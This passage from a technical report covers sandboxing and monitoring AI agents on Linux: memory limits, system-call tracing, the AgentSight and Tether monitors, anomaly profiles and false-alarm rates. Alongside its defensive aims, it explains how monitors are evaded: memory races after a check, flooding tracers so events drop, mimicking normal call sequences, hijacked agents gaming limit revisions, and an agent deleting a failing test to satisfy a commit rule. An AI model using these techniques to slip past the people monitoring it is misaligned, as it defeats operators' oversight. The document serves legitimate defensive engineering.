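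Anthropic recommends that the operator use these measurements to set two numbers: a guaranteed amount, which the machine keeps available for the agent, and a higher threshold at which the kernel kills processes. The gap should be wide enough to absorb short bursts, but narrow enough that success rates at the two values differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this put the kill threshold at three times the guarantee. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the benchmark's results, the test of Claude Mythos Preview used the same settings.

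The whole machine needs a memory reserve too, because a controller reacts with a delay. TenonAgent starts to free memory when the remaining margin falls into a warning zone and suspends growing sandboxes when it falls into a critical zone. It performed best when each zone covered 12.5% of the memory. Out-of-memory failures returned when the critical zone was 5% or less and the warning zone was small. Zones of 20% to 25% slowed work down because the system intervened too early. On an 8 GB machine, 12.5% is 1 GB. A single command would fill that in a third of a second at the fastest growth in the AgentCgroup measurements, about 3 GB per second.

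The harness should record every kill with the command, its peak memory and the limit it reached. The operator can then repeat a killed command on a disposable machine with twice the memory. If it finishes, the limit was probably too tight. If its memory use grows until it reaches the new limit too, it is more likely a runaway program. A short period without kills is weak evidence that kills are rare, because after n independent runs with none, the true kill rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a rate of 10%, and it takes 300 to lower the bound to 1%.

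Limits need revising whenever the model, the harness or the kind of task changes, because another model may use tools that need more resources. Terminal-Bench now treats any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so everyone has to run the benchmark again. An operator can do this on a smaller scale by rerunning a fixed set of tasks after each change.

### Limits against an attacker

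This procedure assumes that the measured programs are not malicious. That is the right assumption for a benchmark, because its maintainers want scores to reflect ability and so raise a limit until further increases stop affecting the results. But attacks have no typical memory use to measure, and a hijacked script can stay just below any limit the operator chooses. To guard against attacks, operators have to base the limit on how much harm a program could do without reaching it. An eight-hour time limit is harmless in a disposable container that can't reach anything else, but on a company network it would let a script that sends 100 requests per second send 2.88 million.

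An attacker can also make bursts coincide. In the earlier example, 200 agents shared 128 GB because only about four of them were likely to need their full 4,060 MB at once. If all 200 read the same document containing a prompt injection, they could try to use 812 GB at once. Zhang and colleagues tested TenonAgent on many simultaneous copies of one task, whose heavy phases overlapped, and it completed them without failures. But the tasks were benign, and the system could learn to predict their memory use. Where different customers share a machine, a hard limit on each customer's parent cgroup is safer. If these limits add up to no more than the machine's memory, one customer's hijacked agents cannot use up another's share.

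An attacker can also exploit automatic revision of limits. If the operator raises a limit after every series of kills, a hijacked agent can cause kills on purpose until the limit is high enough. It can also declare that every command needs a lot of memory. The operator should therefore use declarations and recorded kills to adjust limits only below a fixed ceiling, and should raise that ceiling based only on runs with trusted inputs.

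## Recording what a program does

A hijacked script can read a private key and send it to another machine in a few milliseconds, while staying far below any sensible limit on time or memory. The kernel's counters would show how much time and memory the script used, but not which file it opened or which machine it contacted. To find that out, a monitor needs a trace, an ordered record of the events a running program produced. Linux offers several ways to collect one, and they intercept the program at different places. The place determines what the trace contains, whether the monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, and how much the tracing slows the program down.

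### Eight events from a Python script

Suppose an agent writes a Python script that reads a settings file, runs `git status` and connects to a server whose address is in the file. A tracer would record hundreds of system calls while Python starts and loads its modules. The relevant calls are below, slightly simplified, with each result after the arrow.

| Process | Event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
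| 4100 | `openat("/work/settings.ini", read-only)` → 3 | Python asks for the settings file. The kernel agrees and returns a file descriptor, the number by which the process will refer to the open file |
| 4100 | `read(3)` → 212 | Python reads 212 bytes from the file |
| 4100 | `close(3)` → 0 | Python closes the file, which frees the number 3. A result of 0 means success |
| 4100 | `clone()` → 4101 | Python starts a child process, which is still a copy of Python |
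| 4101 | `execve("/usr/bin/git", "git status")` → 0 | The child replaces Python with Git |
| 4101 | `exit_group(0)` | Git ends and reports success |
| 4100 | `socket(internet)` → 3 | Python creates an endpoint for a connection, and the kernel uses the number 3 again |
| 4100 | `connect(3, 203.0.113.7, port 443)` → 0 | Python connects to the server on the usual port for encrypted web traffic |

A monitor has to interpret each event in light of earlier ones. Descriptor 3 is a file in the second event and a network connection in the last, so the monitor has to track what each descriptor currently refers to. It also has to follow the process numbers to attribute Git's actions to the script. Process names are a poor substitute for these numbers. In a sample trace in pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), which documents tracing in the gVisor sandbox, a shell starts the program `sleep`, and the new process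 is still named `bash` when it asks the kernel to load `sleep`.

The result of each call also matters. If `openat` had returned an error, the script would have tried and failed to read the settings. A tracer that records only the start of each call can't distinguish that failure from a successful call.

The main tracing methods differ in what they could do with this script.

| Method | Where it attaches | What it records | Can it stop an action beforehand? |
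|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | A process and its children | System calls, registers and memory | Yes, but the program may change an argument after the check |
| seccomp filter | The start of each system call | The call's number and the plain values of its arguments | Yes |
| seccomp user notification | The start of selected system calls | The same, plus any memory a supervisor reads | Yes, safely if the supervisor carries out the call itself |
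| Linux audit system | Fixed points in the kernel | Events that match the operator's rules | No |
| eBPF on tracepoints | Fixed points in the kernel | System calls, their results and process starts | No |
| eBPF on security hooks | The kernel's permission checks | The file, process or connection concerned | Yes |
| gVisor | A separate kernel inside the sandbox | System calls with full file paths | gVisor can, but its external monitor reacts afterwards |
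| Python audit hooks | The Python interpreter | Operations in Python, including text that Python runs as code | Yes, within that interpreter |

### Stopping the program at every call

Debuggers and `strace`, a common tool for listing system calls, use the system call `ptrace` to control another process. *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024) explains that the kernel can stop the program whenever it enters or leaves a system call, while the controlling process, or tracer, reads the program's registers and memory. The tracer can also follow new child processes automatically. To block a system call, the tracer replaces its number with −1, and the kernel skips it.

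Each stop makes the kernel switch from the program to the tracer and back, which is slow. gVisor (2021) measured a trivial system call at 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux and 6,249 nanoseconds when gVisor intercepted it with ptrace. The larger figure includes gVisor's own handling of the call, so it is only a rough guide to the overhead of `strace`. If each call takes an extra 6.2 microseconds, a program that makes 1,000 calls a second would take about 0.6% longer, and one that makes 50,000 calls a second, perhaps because it searches through many small files, would take about 31% longer. Using a seccomp filter to trace only selected calls reduces the slowdown.

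A process can have only one ptrace tracer. A malicious program can take that role itself and block the monitor (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*). The harness can prevent this by attaching before the program runs its first instruction and tracing every child process from its start. Despite its weaknesses, ptrace is useful where an operator has no access to the host machine, as in many serverless cloud services.

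### Why a filter can't read a file name

Seccomp is the kernel's mechanism for filtering system calls. A filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call a process makes. The filter can allow the call, log it, return an error, refer it to another process or kill the calling process. Child processes inherit the filter, and a process can later tighten its filters but never relax them (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026, *SysComb*). A harness can therefore install a filter just before it starts a command.

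When the Python script opens `settings.ini`, it passes the kernel a pointer, which is the address in the script's memory where the file name begins, for example 0x7f3a20. The filter receives this number but can't read the memory there. The same name may be at another address on the next run, so a rule about the number itself would be useless.

A filter can refuse all internet connections, because a program passes the network type as a plain number when it creates a socket. But it can't allow connections to only one server, because the server's address is in memory, which the filter can't read. Similarly, it can refuse `openat` whenever the program asks for write access, but it can't protect one particular file. The newer call `openat2` puts even the request for write access in memory, so the operator would have to refuse that call entirely to block writes.

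The kernel's designers deliberately prevented seccomp filters from following pointers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this stops a program from deceiving a filter by changing the memory after the check. It also warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as one component among several.

### The race between check and use

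Seccomp user notification seems to remove the restriction. The kernel suspends the thread that made the call and informs a supervisor, a separate process that can read the thread's memory and find the file name. The supervisor can then refuse the call or tell the kernel to continue with it. Continuing is unsafe if the decision depended on the name:

1. A thread asks to open the file whose name is at a certain address.
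2. The supervisor reads the address, finds the permitted name `settings.ini` and approves the call.
3. Another thread of the same program writes a different name to that memory.
4. The kernel copies the name from memory and opens the other file.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Suspending the calling thread doesn't help, because other threads share its memory and keep running. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore states that user notification is not a way to implement a security policy. Tools that only record are vulnerable too, because their trace would contain `settings.ini` even though the program opened something else.

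Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, or 69%, are exposed because they take at least one pointer to the program's memory. Most of these pointers lead to data or options that security tools seldom record, but 96 calls take a pointer to a file name or file handle, and eight take one to a network address. The proportion of exposed calls is slightly higher, at 30 of 41, or 73%, among those used in the attack signatures of Falco, a widely used monitor.

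The remedy is to check the same copy of the name that the kernel will use. A supervisor can do this by copying the name into its own memory, opening the file itself and handing the program a descriptor for the open file. The kernel then never reads the name from the program's memory, so later changes there have no effect. The supervisor should also check which file it has opened, because a harmless name may be a link to a sensitive file. After reading the name, it must also confirm that the call is still pending, because a signal may have interrupted the program and the memory may now hold something else.

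This takes several switches between processes for each call, so it suits rare operations better than frequent ones, such as a compiler opening files. For frequent operations, it is better to check later in the kernel, after the kernel has made its copy.

### Audit records and eBPF programs

The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and records events without intervening in them. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes how it works. The kernel compares each event with the operator's rules, puts a record in a buffer if a rule matches, and lets the program continue. A separate process, usually `auditd`, later takes the records out of the buffer and saves them, by which time the program may have finished. The audit system predates containers and doesn't record which container an event came from, so on a machine with many agents, other software has to identify the container.

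With eBPF, the operator can choose what the kernel records and process the events in the kernel before sending them to another program. An eBPF program attached to a tracepoint runs at a fixed place in the kernel, such as the start or end of a system call. Kernel developers try to keep these places stable between versions. But at the start of a call, the arguments are still in the monitored program's memory, so that program can change them after the trace records them and before the kernel reads them.

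Linux Security Module hooks, or security hooks, run later in a system call, after the kernel has copied the arguments and found the file they refer to. Before the kernel opens a file or accepts a connection, it calls these hooks to check whether the installed security modules allow it. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* explains that privileged users can attach eBPF programs to the hooks to record operations or refuse them before they happen. If such a program is last in the chain of security modules, it runs only for operations that all the others have allowed, so the trace omits attempts that another module blocked.

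A security hook shows what a program is trying to do to a file, but not always which system call it used, because several calls can lead to the same check. Hooks also don't cover every operation, so some operators combine them with tracepoints.

A product described as "eBPF-based" may or may not be able to block a program's actions. Rossi and colleagues divide the popular tools into two groups. KubeArmor and Tetragon can enforce rules inside the kernel, while Falco, Sysdig and Tracee concentrate on detection and leave any response to a process outside the kernel. The program keeps running while that process receives the event, so it may, for example, delete a file before the process reacts.

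SysComb blocks forbidden system calls inside the kernel, and the set of permitted calls depends on the program's current phase. For example, a web server may need to load libraries while it starts but not while it answers requests. The developer marks where each new phase begins in the code, and the system learns the permitted calls from earlier runs. This is practical for a server that runs the same code for months, but an agent's new script has no earlier runs to learn from.

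### Tracing above the kernel

gVisor runs a kernel of its own as an ordinary program between the sandboxed code and the host. It handles the code's system calls itself, so it can record them in detail. The version that pkg.go.dev documents has 973 trace points. A basic record contains only the call's number and six arguments, as in a seccomp filter, but for many calls gVisor can add the file name and translate a descriptor such as 3 into a full path.

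gVisor sends these events to a monitoring process outside the sandbox. In an example by Voznika (2022), in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, an attacker takes over a web server, writes a script to the temporary folder and makes it executable. The server never does this in normal operation, so the monitor raises an alert and can also kill the container. However, the events arrive asynchronously, which means that the file is already executable when the monitor reacts. The programming interface would allow a component inside gVisor to make some operations fail, but the two components supplied with it only forward the events or discard them.

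Most of gVisor's slowdown comes from replacing the kernel, not from tracing. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure calculation or memory access, because that code runs directly on the processor. Programs slow down more if they make many system calls, open many files or use the network heavily. The guide's figures are outdated, though. In a reply to *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), Zach Koopmans explains that they are about six years old and predate Systrap, gVisor's current method of intercepting calls, which performs much better. The method also made a large difference in the 2021 measurements, where the trivial call took 6,249 nanoseconds with ptrace and 830 with the processor's support for virtual machines.

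Language-level hooks monitor a program from inside its interpreter. Since version 3.8, Python has been able to call an audit hook, a function that receives the name and arguments of an operation before Python carries it out. If the hook raises an exception, Python cancels the operation. In the settings script, the hook would receive the path of the file, the command line of the child process and the address of the server. The hook can also receive information that never reaches the kernel, such as the decoded text when a script decodes hidden text and runs it as code.

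But the hook covers only that one interpreter. It would record that Python started Git, but nothing that Git did afterwards. Libraries written in C can also make system calls without triggering the hook. And because the hook runs in the same process as the code it observes, that code could tamper with it. An operator can use the hook to help interpret a trace, but needs a monitor outside the process to enforce anything against hostile code. The overhead depends mostly on the hook function, since ordinary arithmetic doesn't trigger it.

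### Costs on the same workloads

Overheads from different studies are rarely comparable. One study may measure processor time and another elapsed time, and tracing adds more overhead to a program that constantly creates files than to one that calculates. Houssel and colleagues tested different types of eBPF program on the same three workloads: 50,000 network connections, 50,000 new files and 50,000 runs of a tiny program. In each workload, they recorded only one kind of event, such as the creation of a file. The table gives the additional processor time.

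| eBPF program | Connections | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On tracepoints, recording only the start of calls | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| On security hooks, recording permitted operations | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The difference is larger than it looks, because excluding refused calls requires the tracepoint program to run again at the end of each call, which roughly doubles its work per event. The security hook for new files also ran only 50,000 times, while the system-call programs had to examine 100,000 file openings to find the 50,000 that created a file.

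On a shared machine, tracing uses less processor time if it ignores other containers from the start. From Linux 6.0, an operator can do this by attaching a security-hook program to a single cgroup. When a second, irrelevant container ran the same process workload, this method added 0.45% to the processor time. Running the program for both containers and discarding the irrelevant events inside the kernel added 0.85%, and recording everything and sorting it afterwards added 1.66%.

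Complete tracing tools can add far more overhead. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested `auditd`, Sysdig and the research system CamFlow with a simulated mail server, which mainly uses files, and a script that repeatedly starts a small program. They configured `auditd` and Sysdig to log 80 system calls, including every read and write. Where necessary, they slowed the workloads until the tools lost less than 10% of events.

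| | auditd | Sysdig | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's processor time relative to the mail server's | 654% | 165% | 362% |
| Tool's processor time relative to the script's | 359% | 131% | 583% |
| Log from three minutes of the mail server | 26 GB | 9 GB | 41 GB |

CamFlow ran in a virtual machine and records somewhat different events, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others. Sekar and colleagues then built eAudit, which uses eBPF on tracepoints and stores its records much more compactly. Its overhead by the same measure was 4.5%. Tracing many system calls therefore doesn't have to add much overhead, and much of the older tools' overhead comes from how they transfer and write the records. In independent tests, Houssel and colleagues found that eAudit lost no events and had overheads of 5.9% for network connections and 12% for files.

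### Events that never reach the log

A tracer normally puts events in a buffer, and a separate collector takes them out. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 events, the programs on the machine produce 50,000 a second and the collector can process 30,000. The buffer fills after five seconds, or later if it is larger, and from then on the tracer has to discard 40% of events or make the programs wait.

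Losses in practice are often much greater. On the unmodified mail-server workload, CamFlow lost about 66% of the events that Sekar and colleagues counted, and another research system, ProvBPF, lost 98%. Sysdig recorded every event only after they slowed the workload to about a third of its speed. Houssel and colleagues found that all four tools that build cause-and-effect graphs lost 90% to 100% of their events in most workloads.

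In tests by Sekar and colleagues, `auditd` lost no records but slowed the programs by a factor of five to eight, while *Ellipsis* reports that it lost records. The difference is probably due to configuration, because the audit system can either make programs wait or drop records when its buffer is full.

An attacker can also cause lost events on purpose. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when one process produces events so fast that they crowd out all other processes' events. The process needs no special privileges, and ordinary cgroup limits don't prevent the problem, because the collector does the extra work outside the process's cgroup. Sysdig dropped up to 90% of events. Tools that gave the collector more resources kept the events but slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average. A test suite written by an agent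 could have the same effect by accident.

NODROP avoids dropping events by giving every thread its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread has to process its own events before it can continue, and the time counts towards its own resource limits. A process that generates many events therefore slows mainly itself. NODROP recorded all events and slowed three popular applications by 4.0% on average, regardless of how many events the busy process generated, but it requires an additional kernel module. With a standard tool, an operator can filter events in the kernel and watch the counter of dropped events. gVisor, for example, retries a set number of times when its monitor doesn't respond, then drops the event and counts it. If the counter rises during a run, the trace is incomplete, and a missing event doesn't mean that nothing happened.

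Events can also disappear after the tracer records them. Sekar and colleagues stopped the workloads at random moments and found between 52,000 and 435,000 records still waiting in memory. An attacker who gained control of the machine at that moment could have deleted them. Quickly sending records to another machine reduces the risk, and eAudit sends records of the most important system calls first.

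### Joining the trace to the model's messages

Even a complete trace doesn't show whether the user or a hidden instruction caused the settings script's connection. AgentSight addresses this semantic gap by recording the agent's conversation with its model alongside the kernel events.

The conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it before encryption and after decryption. It attaches eBPF programs to the functions in the agent's encryption library that send and receive data, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces. Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and connections. To limit the volume, they pass on only events from the agent and its descendants. Zheng and colleagues then join the two streams with three kinds of evidence:

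- **Ancestry.** If the agent started a shell and the shell started Python, AgentSight attributes Python's actions to the agent.
- **Timing.** It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model.
- **Matching arguments.** If the reply contains a file name, web address or command, it looks for the same text in the arguments of later system calls.

AgentSight then uses a second language model to judge whether the actions in the combined record fit the task. In the README attack, AgentSight merged 521 recorded events into 37 before this analysis, and the model gave the run a high attack score.

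Zheng and colleagues describe two other cases, neither of which involved an attacker. In one, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with incorrect arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and the second model identified the repeated error as the cause. In the other, six coding agents worked on one project and produced 3,153 events after merging. These events showed the agents waiting for each other and retrying because several were trying to lock the same files. The individual agents' logs would probably not have revealed this, since each contained only one side of the conflict.

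These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm. Their statement that the three signals establish causes "definitively" is also too strong. If the harness runs two commands at once, both follow the same reply within half a second. If a script computes a file name, the name never appears in the model's text. In both cases, ancestry still connects the activity to the agent, but not to a particular instruction. Ancestry also fails when an unrelated process later reads a file the agent wrote. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. AgentSight's file names are also open to the race because it records them at system calls, and security hooks would provide more reliable names.

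AgentSight added little overhead in three tasks with Claude Code. Exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer (132.33 seconds instead of 127.98), writing code took 4.9% longer (23.64 seconds instead of 22.54), and compiling a project took 0.4% longer (92.72 seconds instead of 92.40). Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it. A model's response time can vary by a second or more between runs, so the differences in the first two tasks may be mostly noise. The percentages can't be compared with the processor time in the eBPF tests because they measure elapsed time, much of which an agent spends waiting for the model. They also don't include the price of the second model's analysis.

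### Sensitive data in traces

A trace detailed enough to explain an agent's behaviour may contain everything the agent worked on. AgentSight stores decrypted prompts and replies, which can include source code, customer records and any password a user pasted into the conversation. If the second model that analyses the trace runs at an outside provider, the operator also sends this material there.

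Traces of system calls contain less, but they can still expose sensitive information. Sekar and colleagues log all arguments except the data that a program reads or writes. Their logs therefore include the full command line of every new process, which sometimes contains access keys, and file names, which can reveal a client or a medical condition. gVisor sensibly leaves out environment variables and the contents of reads and writes unless the operator switches those fields on.

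The operator can record only the fields that the detection rules need. To detect that a key was stolen, a monitor needs the path of the key file and the destination of the connection, but not the key itself. If the command line is needed, the collector can remove known secrets before it saves the record. The log should be on a machine the agent can't reach, since a hijacked agent that could read it would find other agents' secrets collected in one place. The operator can delete full prompts sooner than the list of files and connections.

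Keeping credentials out of the sandbox also keeps them out of traces recorded there. With the placeholder method that Deno Sandbox uses, a tracer inside the sandbox records only the placeholder, even if it captures the complete request before encryption. The real key appears only at the proxy, so the operator should not log the contents of requests there.

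## Detecting bad behaviour with rules and learned profiles

Most events in a trace are harmless. A monitor can pick out the harmful ones by comparing events with rules that people write about what a program must not do, or with a profile of the program's normal behaviour that software learns from earlier runs. Rules tend to miss harmful actions that their author didn't foresee, while profiles tend to flag harmless actions that are new.

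### Rules about a single event

The simplest rules forbid a path, a program or a host. A monitor might refuse any write to `/etc/passwd` (the list of user accounts), any use of `sudo` (which runs commands with administrator rights) and any connection to a host outside the project's list. These rules are fast because the monitor stores nothing between events, and the harness can easily explain a refusal to the agent.

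Rules work badly when the same event is harmless in one task and harmful in another. For example, installing a package may legitimately change `/etc/passwd`. Rules also miss whatever their author didn't list. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had a language model write and refine rules for OpenAgentSafety, a set of workplace tasks in which agents sometimes do harm. The rules selected which actions the same model would inspect before they ran. In five harmful runs, the rules missed the decisive action. A software upgrade and a call in Python didn't match their keywords, and no rule covered a misleading or otherwise harmful final report. The other two actions were clicks in a browser. A better rule would not have caught these, because the trace gave the number of the page element but not its text.

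Rules refined on past failures can also fit those failures too closely. On the 80 runs used for refinement, the combined system detected 95% of harmful runs and flagged 7.5% of harmless ones. On 74 other runs, it detected 78% of harmful runs and flagged 24.2% of harmless ones.

### Rules with memory

Some rules, like Schneider's rule against sending after reading, concern the order of events. Suppose a project requires agents to commit only code that has passed its tests. The monitor can enforce this with a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur.

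| Current state | A source file changes | Tests start | Tests pass | The agent commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Untested | Testing | Untested | Refuse |
| Testing | Untested | Testing | Tested | Refuse |
| Tested | Untested | Testing | Tested | Allow |

A failed test run always leads to "Untested". If the agent edits a file while the tests are running, the machine moves from "Testing" to "Untested" and stays there even if the tests pass, because their result applies to the code as it was before the edit. If several test runs overlap, the monitor must also track which result belongs to which run.

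The rule's author has to define these events in terms of the trace. "Tests start" might be the start of the test program, and "tests pass" its exit with status 0. "A source file changes" has to exclude the cache files that the tests write, or every test run would invalidate its own result. Even a correct state machine restricts only the order of events, so an agent can satisfy this rule by deleting a failing test and running the rest.

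### Tether and its proofs

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a monitor from Google DeepMind that combines rules with memory and mathematical proofs about them. In their main example, an agent may upload a status report to a website but must not send out the company's inventory:

1. The agent uploads the report. Tether allows this because the report is public.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive.
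3. The agent runs the same upload command again, and Tether refuses it.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, while `strace` records its system calls and a proxy holds its network requests. Tether translates the recorded calls into eleven types of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`, and checks them against the policy. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far. If an action violates the policy, Tether discards the file changes.

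Tether's memory consists of a label for each file and host, a label for what the agent has already read, and the agent's privilege level. These labels persist until an action changes them. By contrast, Dogwood, Amazon's policy language for agents, searches a log of past events and by default looks back at most 24 hours. Sistla and colleagues point out that a Dogwood rule against uploading a copied file would therefore allow the upload a day after the copy.

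The policy and the rules for updating the labels are written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check mathematical proofs. Write S₀ for the starting state, Π for the policy and a for any finite sequence of actions. A safety proof then establishes that

∀a: ¬bad(exec(Π, S₀, a))

Here exec gives the state after the monitor has handled all the actions, and "bad" describes a condition that must never occur, such as secret data reaching the agent. The proof shows by induction that the condition doesn't hold at the start and that no permitted action can bring it about, so the result covers action sequences of any length.

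Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees for the policy in their experiments, including that secret data never reaches a host outside the local network and that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. They also proved general properties of the policy language, such as that adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's refusal. They used a language model to find proofs for specific policies, and Lean checks every step, so using the model doesn't weaken the results.

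The proofs apply to abstract actions. They carry over to real commands only if the kernel, the tracer, the file layer, the proxy and Lean's own software work correctly, and the translation into abstract actions is complete. The completeness of the translation is the most doubtful of these assumptions. To test it, Sistla and colleagues generated random scripts whose data flows they knew in advance. They also had another AI agent attack Tether in ten tasks. The attacks exposed gaps in the tracing, such as the handling of files with more than one name, and their success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. This is encouraging, but the same kind of test had guided the repairs, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

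On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Fifty of the false alarms involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven involved undeclared hosts. In the other 17, the agent had read files labelled secret or sensitive, for example by searching the whole disk for a word. Tether cannot determine from system calls whether the agent used what it read, so it assumes the agent did.

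The perfect detection rate depends heavily on what the test counted as "within its scope". The test left out runs with background processes or database queries, whose effects Tether doesn't model in detail. An operator can forbid both, but many coding tasks need them. The test also left out attacks that break no rule about files or hosts, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent may edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require judging content. The 4.7% may also be too favourable, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs.

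Tether also takes effort to set up and slows programs down. The policy has 24 rules and long lists of paths and hosts, and the operator has to adjust labels and permissions for each task. Sistla and colleagues report that `strace` slowed their experiments significantly but give no figure. They suggest replacing it with a faster tracer, such as one based on eBPF.

### Profiles of normal system calls

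A learned profile doesn't require anyone to list forbidden actions. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues introduced the idea for system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They found that the order of calls within a short stretch hardly changes between runs, even though a program's complete sequence of calls may differ every time. Their method records which calls follow each other within a small window during normal runs, then flags combinations it hasn't recorded.

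Suppose a program normally reads one file and writes another. Its calls, slightly simplified, are `open`, `read`, `close`, `open`, `write`, `close`. With a window of three calls, the profile contains these combinations:

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read` or `write` | `close` |
| `read` | `close` | `open` |
| `close` | `open` | `write` |
| `write` | `close` | None |

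In a later run, the program sends its output to another machine, and the calls are `open`, `read`, `close`, `connect`, `write`, `close`. This run contains nine pairs of calls, five of neighbours and four of calls two steps apart. Four of the nine are new. In the profile, `connect` never follows `close` or comes two steps after `read`. The profile also has no entry for `connect`, so the pairs it forms with the later `write` and `close` don't match. The mismatch rate is 4/9, or 44%.

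The method ignores file names and other arguments. If the program reads a private key instead of its usual input and writes it to a shared folder, the six calls are the same as in the normal run, and the mismatch rate is zero. An attacker who knows the profile can also imitate normal sequences.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the profile had only about 1,500 entries. Other programs running normally had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against this profile, so the method distinguished them from `sendmail`. Successful attacks on `sendmail` and a printing program produced rates of 0.3% to 4.2% against each program's own profile.

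A higher rate didn't always mean greater danger, because a profile measures how unusual a run is, and an unusual run may be harmless. A configuration mistake that made two accounts forward mail to each other endlessly produced a rate of 1.8%, six times that of the least visible attack. The experiments also don't show how many false alarms the method would raise on a busy mail server, since Forrest and colleagues built the profile from artificial messages and set no alarm threshold.

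### Profiles for agents

The method relies on the program staying the same. Forrest and colleagues expected it to suit many programs because a program's code is fixed and makes system calls at fixed places. An agent's new script has no earlier runs to learn from, which is also a problem for SysComb. Profiling the agent as a whole doesn't solve this, because the agent may edit a web page and then analyse a database. Even on a single task, the agent in the AgentCgroup study wrote three different solutions in three runs. A profile built from a few tasks would therefore flag much of the next task. Adding thousands more tasks might put so many combinations in the profile that an attack would fit it too.

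The operator can instead profile individual programs that behave more consistently than the whole agent. A compiler runs the same code whichever agent starts it, so its profile could be used to flag an unexpected network connection. A test runner is less suitable because it executes code that the agent has written.

Agents with a fixed workflow are also easier to profile. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that submits purchase requests. It records tool calls instead of system calls. From normal runs, it learns which tools come before which others and divides each run into short units that always have the same order. For example, a patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. The agent can consult the two departments in either order, but it must analyse the symptoms first.

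A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unknown unit or a known unit whose conditions aren't met. It would flag a referral to an ear, nose and throat department for foot pain, even if the agent called the tools in the normal order.

With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96.3% of abnormal runs in the clinic and 93.3% in purchasing, compared with 77.7% and 75.7% for the same model without a profile. Without the division into units, the combined score for detection and precision in the clinic (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.965 to 0.756.

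Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the workflow (94.3%). This is a good result for agents whose steps rarely change. A coding agent is harder to profile by its sequence of tool calls, because it does most of its work through one shell tool and the sequence may be little more than repeated calls to that tool.

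### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful. The monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 0.99 true alarms and 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100, false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(harmful | alarm) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.999) ≈ 1%

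If someone needs five minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take more than eight hours a day.

Detecting more of the harmful actions would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all of them would still raise only one true alarm a day, instead of 0.99, alongside 100 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless actions. Axelsson concludes from this kind of calculation, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance, and that the false-alarm rate needed may be too low to achieve in some cases.

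Published results can hide the problem because researchers usually test detectors on a far higher proportion of attacks than an operator would encounter. The figures for TraceAegis in the clinic imply that it flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs and 289 of 300 abnormal ones, so almost 97% of its alarms were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the same detector would raise about 35 false alarms for each true one, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

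False alarm rates per action also cannot be compared directly with rates per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions and a run has 50 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, assuming the errors are independent. That is close to Tether's 4.7% for whole runs.

The operator can reduce alarms by running a slower, more precise check on whatever the first check flags. If the second check dismisses 95% of false alarms and keeps 90% of true ones, about five false alarms and 0.9 true ones remain each day. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.

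Zhang and colleagues' system has this structure, with a language model as the second check. On 149 test runs, it flagged 5.9% of harmless runs, compared with 11.8% when the model inspected every action. The rules also reduced inspections from 8.15 to 2.33 per run, but detection fell from 81.5% to 72.8%. The additional inspections are probably worth the money when a missed action could do serious damage, such as deleting a company's only copy of its data.

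### Processor load as evidence

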